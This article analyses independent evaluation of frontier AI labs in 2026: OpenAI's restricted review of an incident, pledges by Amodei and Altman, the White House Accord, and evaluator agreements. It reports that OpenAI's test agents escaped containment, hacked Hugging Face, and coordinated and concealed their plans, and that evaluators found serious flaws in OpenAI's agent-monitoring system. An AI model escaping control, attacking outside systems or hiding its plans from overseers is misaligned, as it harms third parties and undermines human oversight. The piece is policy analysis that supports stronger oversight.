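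In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the review, according to CNBC (2026), so the case is a good test of what an unpaid evaluator can accomplish.

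The researchers first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the review to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. On either account, most of the two months fell outside the review. OpenAI's own report covered the full period, but in less depth.

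The short visits probably made the findings less reliable. The team had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the AI agents often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. Investigators with no ties to OpenAI would have had the same problem, and more time would have let people check more of the output themselves.

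OpenAI could redact the text, but it does not seem to have used this power to hide bad news. The 91-page report disclosed that the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's control over the scope probably mattered more than its control over the text, because readers can allow for a disclosed redaction but cannot know what the team would have found in the weeks it did not examine.

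METR later said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, when the airline cannot limit the Board to six days.

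METR and Redwood accepted tighter publication terms for another review at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had deep access to internal code and documents, but worked under escort and on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They did publish that they had found serious flaws and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. In the Hugging Face review, both organisations had been able to tell readers whether redactions mattered. The terms differed because the organisations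 had negotiated them separately for each review, and no rule required OpenAI to keep them the same.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors followed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak directly to staff and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

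Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's employees. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority and independence, because bank supervisors have legal powers and work for the state, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there at Anthropic's invitation.

The embedded evaluators' main job would be to find out whether the company does what it says. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check that it keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. They could therefore discover that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds without acting on it, but none of these duties would let them change a threshold they thought was too high.

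Embedding evaluators makes technical sense because an evaluator who sees a model only in the last two weeks before release cannot test what it did during training, however honest they are. Apollo Research argued in late September that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. He also promised more news soon, but his post, which Secondo Piano News' *L'AI fa paura, freniamo* translates, gave no terms on payment, choice of evaluator or publication.

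### The White House Accord

The companies made a broader but weaker promise on 29 September. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team determines whether those controls work.
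- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer is the closest thing to a national rule on outside evaluation, but the Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not define "independent", set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish an audit. The government neither selects nor approves the auditor. A company could hire an audit firm that has large contracts with other parts of its business, show the results only to its board, and still meet its commitment.

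The fourth layer could help if directors used it. An auditor that reports to a board committee depends less on the executives whose work it judges, which is one reason public companies use audit committees. But the directors still owe their duties to the company, and the Accord does not state what they must do after a serious finding.

### Accenture at Anthropic

In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as CNBC reports.

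Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A finding that Claude was unsafe could make it harder for Accenture to sell projects built on Claude, even if its evaluation fee stayed the same. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the relationship as a possible conflict of interest. Wavestone had the same kind of tie to Microsoft while supporting the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice.

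Accenture is large enough to easily meet a limit on revenue from any one client, but such a limit would miss the sales partnership, which could be worth far more than the evaluation. The two companies could have dealt with much of the problem on the day of the announcement by publishing the approximate value of both relationships and keeping anyone who sells Claude projects off the evaluation.

Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to pilot parts of the arrangement with their own money. Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, but it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. Employee-level access can therefore greatly increase what the evaluator knows but add much less to what the public can check.

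### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
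| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

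This is much more than the Hugging Face team got. Three people on site for six days is at most 18 working days, while six people for four months is about 500. Apollo also seems to have contributed to the criteria. It will test four claims, for example that training did not reward subversion, and it had published its own framework of four claims for such assessments on 1 October.

The terms still give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged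 in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. Apollo had also called for "employee-equivalent access" seven weeks before it signed.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four evaluators good choices, but he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The agreements probably satisfy the Accord, which sets no level of access, but they do not yet satisfy Altman's pledge.

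Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But a possible buyer can create a similar conflict of interest to a possible employer, since Goodfire's founders and investors might prefer to keep the option of a sale open.

Apollo negotiated the most detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its findings.

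This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company the most control over the least documented facts. A writer in the Financial Express suggests a compromise in which the company can correct errors but an independent security expert decides what is too dangerous to publish. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction, and any serious disagreement.

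The table compares these arrangements with the promises that came before them.

| Arrangement | Access | Choice of evaluator | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge | Permanent, at employee level | METR named as an example | No settled system | No editorial control by Anthropic, which may remove sensitive information |
| Altman's pledge | Employee-like | No terms given | No terms given | No terms given |
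| White House Accord | Not specified | The company finds a partner | Not specified | No duty to publish |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Employee-like | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | No common standard for reporting findings |
| OpenAI's agreements | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI | METR takes none | Differs by evaluator |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI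 would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The two accounts could describe the same events. If an employee gave an evaluator a document that the agreed terms did not cover, OpenAI could call it mishandling sensitive information, and the employee could call it helping an investigation. Which description is fairer depends on what the employee shared, what METR was entitled to see, and how clearly OpenAI had explained this to its staff. Neither side's public statements establish these facts, so the dismissals do not prove retaliation.

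The dismissals may still discourage other employees. Someone who isn't sure what they're allowed to discuss, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably tell an evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with each evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

According to Mowshowitz, all three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Balesni added that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. The three knew what the METR team had and had not been able to see, although they were also in a dispute with their former employer and so had reasons to judge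 it harshly.

### Whether developers should write the audit standards

Anthropic and OpenAI both want developers to help set the standards for this kind of work. Amodei argues that companies should set standards together in parallel with regulation, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. He expects this to work better with permanent embedded evaluators, who could verify that each company keeps to the agreement. OpenAI wrote the protocols for its November assessments with input from the evaluators and shared them to advance discussion of common norms. It has also published advice on what outside evaluators should report, including the claim that the test was meant to examine. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

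Some of this is useful, because a report that states its claim in advance is easier to criticise, and anyone outside OpenAI would have struggled to work out which internal records an evaluator of its training runs needs. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group behind California's IVO law, expects companies to find it "really difficult" to work out on their own how to engage with evaluators. But he thinks it is worth practising until the government's role becomes clear.

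Critics told CNBC that letting the companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Even if developers agreed on excellent rules for describing a test, they could also agree that ten days is long enough to run it. An evaluator could refuse ten days from one company if another offered 20, but it would have no better offer if all of them offered ten. Amodei accepts that some coordination between competitors is legally difficult and wants the American government to grant an antitrust exemption. An exemption limited to safety commitments would carry less risk than one that also let companies agree on the terms they offer evaluators.

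The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned in a September 2026 paper about capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee, and about "regulatory moats", which are rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. For example, a standard that required four embedded teams would be a minor expense for OpenAI but might be impossible for a start-up. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper also criticised industry proposals for focusing on catastrophic risk, which could leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. Even a fully independent evaluator would not look for harms the company had left out of the audit.

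Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta, also doubts that outside testing can change a company's behaviour without other tools. None of the autumn pledges committed a company to stop a release because an evaluator objected.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel, proposed firmer terms in a letter that September. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. OpenAI's November agreements meet the request for several groups, but the four groups have different levels of access, and none has as much as an employee.

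Giving several evaluators equal access would weaken a developer's bargaining power. If only one has seen the evidence, the developer can drop it after a harsh report, leaving no other evaluator able to confirm its findings. If four have access, dropping one would look suspicious, and the other three could still publish. But equal access would do little about the outlook that evaluators in a small field share.

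Governments have been less specific. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested that mid-sized countries could join California and use their combined economic weight to get the largest companies to follow such guidelines. The statement's main value is probably that companies would find it harder to ignore the whole group than a single small market.

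Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that only a legal mandate would improve evaluators' bargaining position, and that it would need to specify how extensive evaluations must be. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that relies on independent verification organisations. However, Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This objection seems weaker for frontier developers than for most companies, since OpenAI, under no obligation, already offered less than its chief executive had promised.

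California may be the first to decide whether to require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to report on both questions in November.
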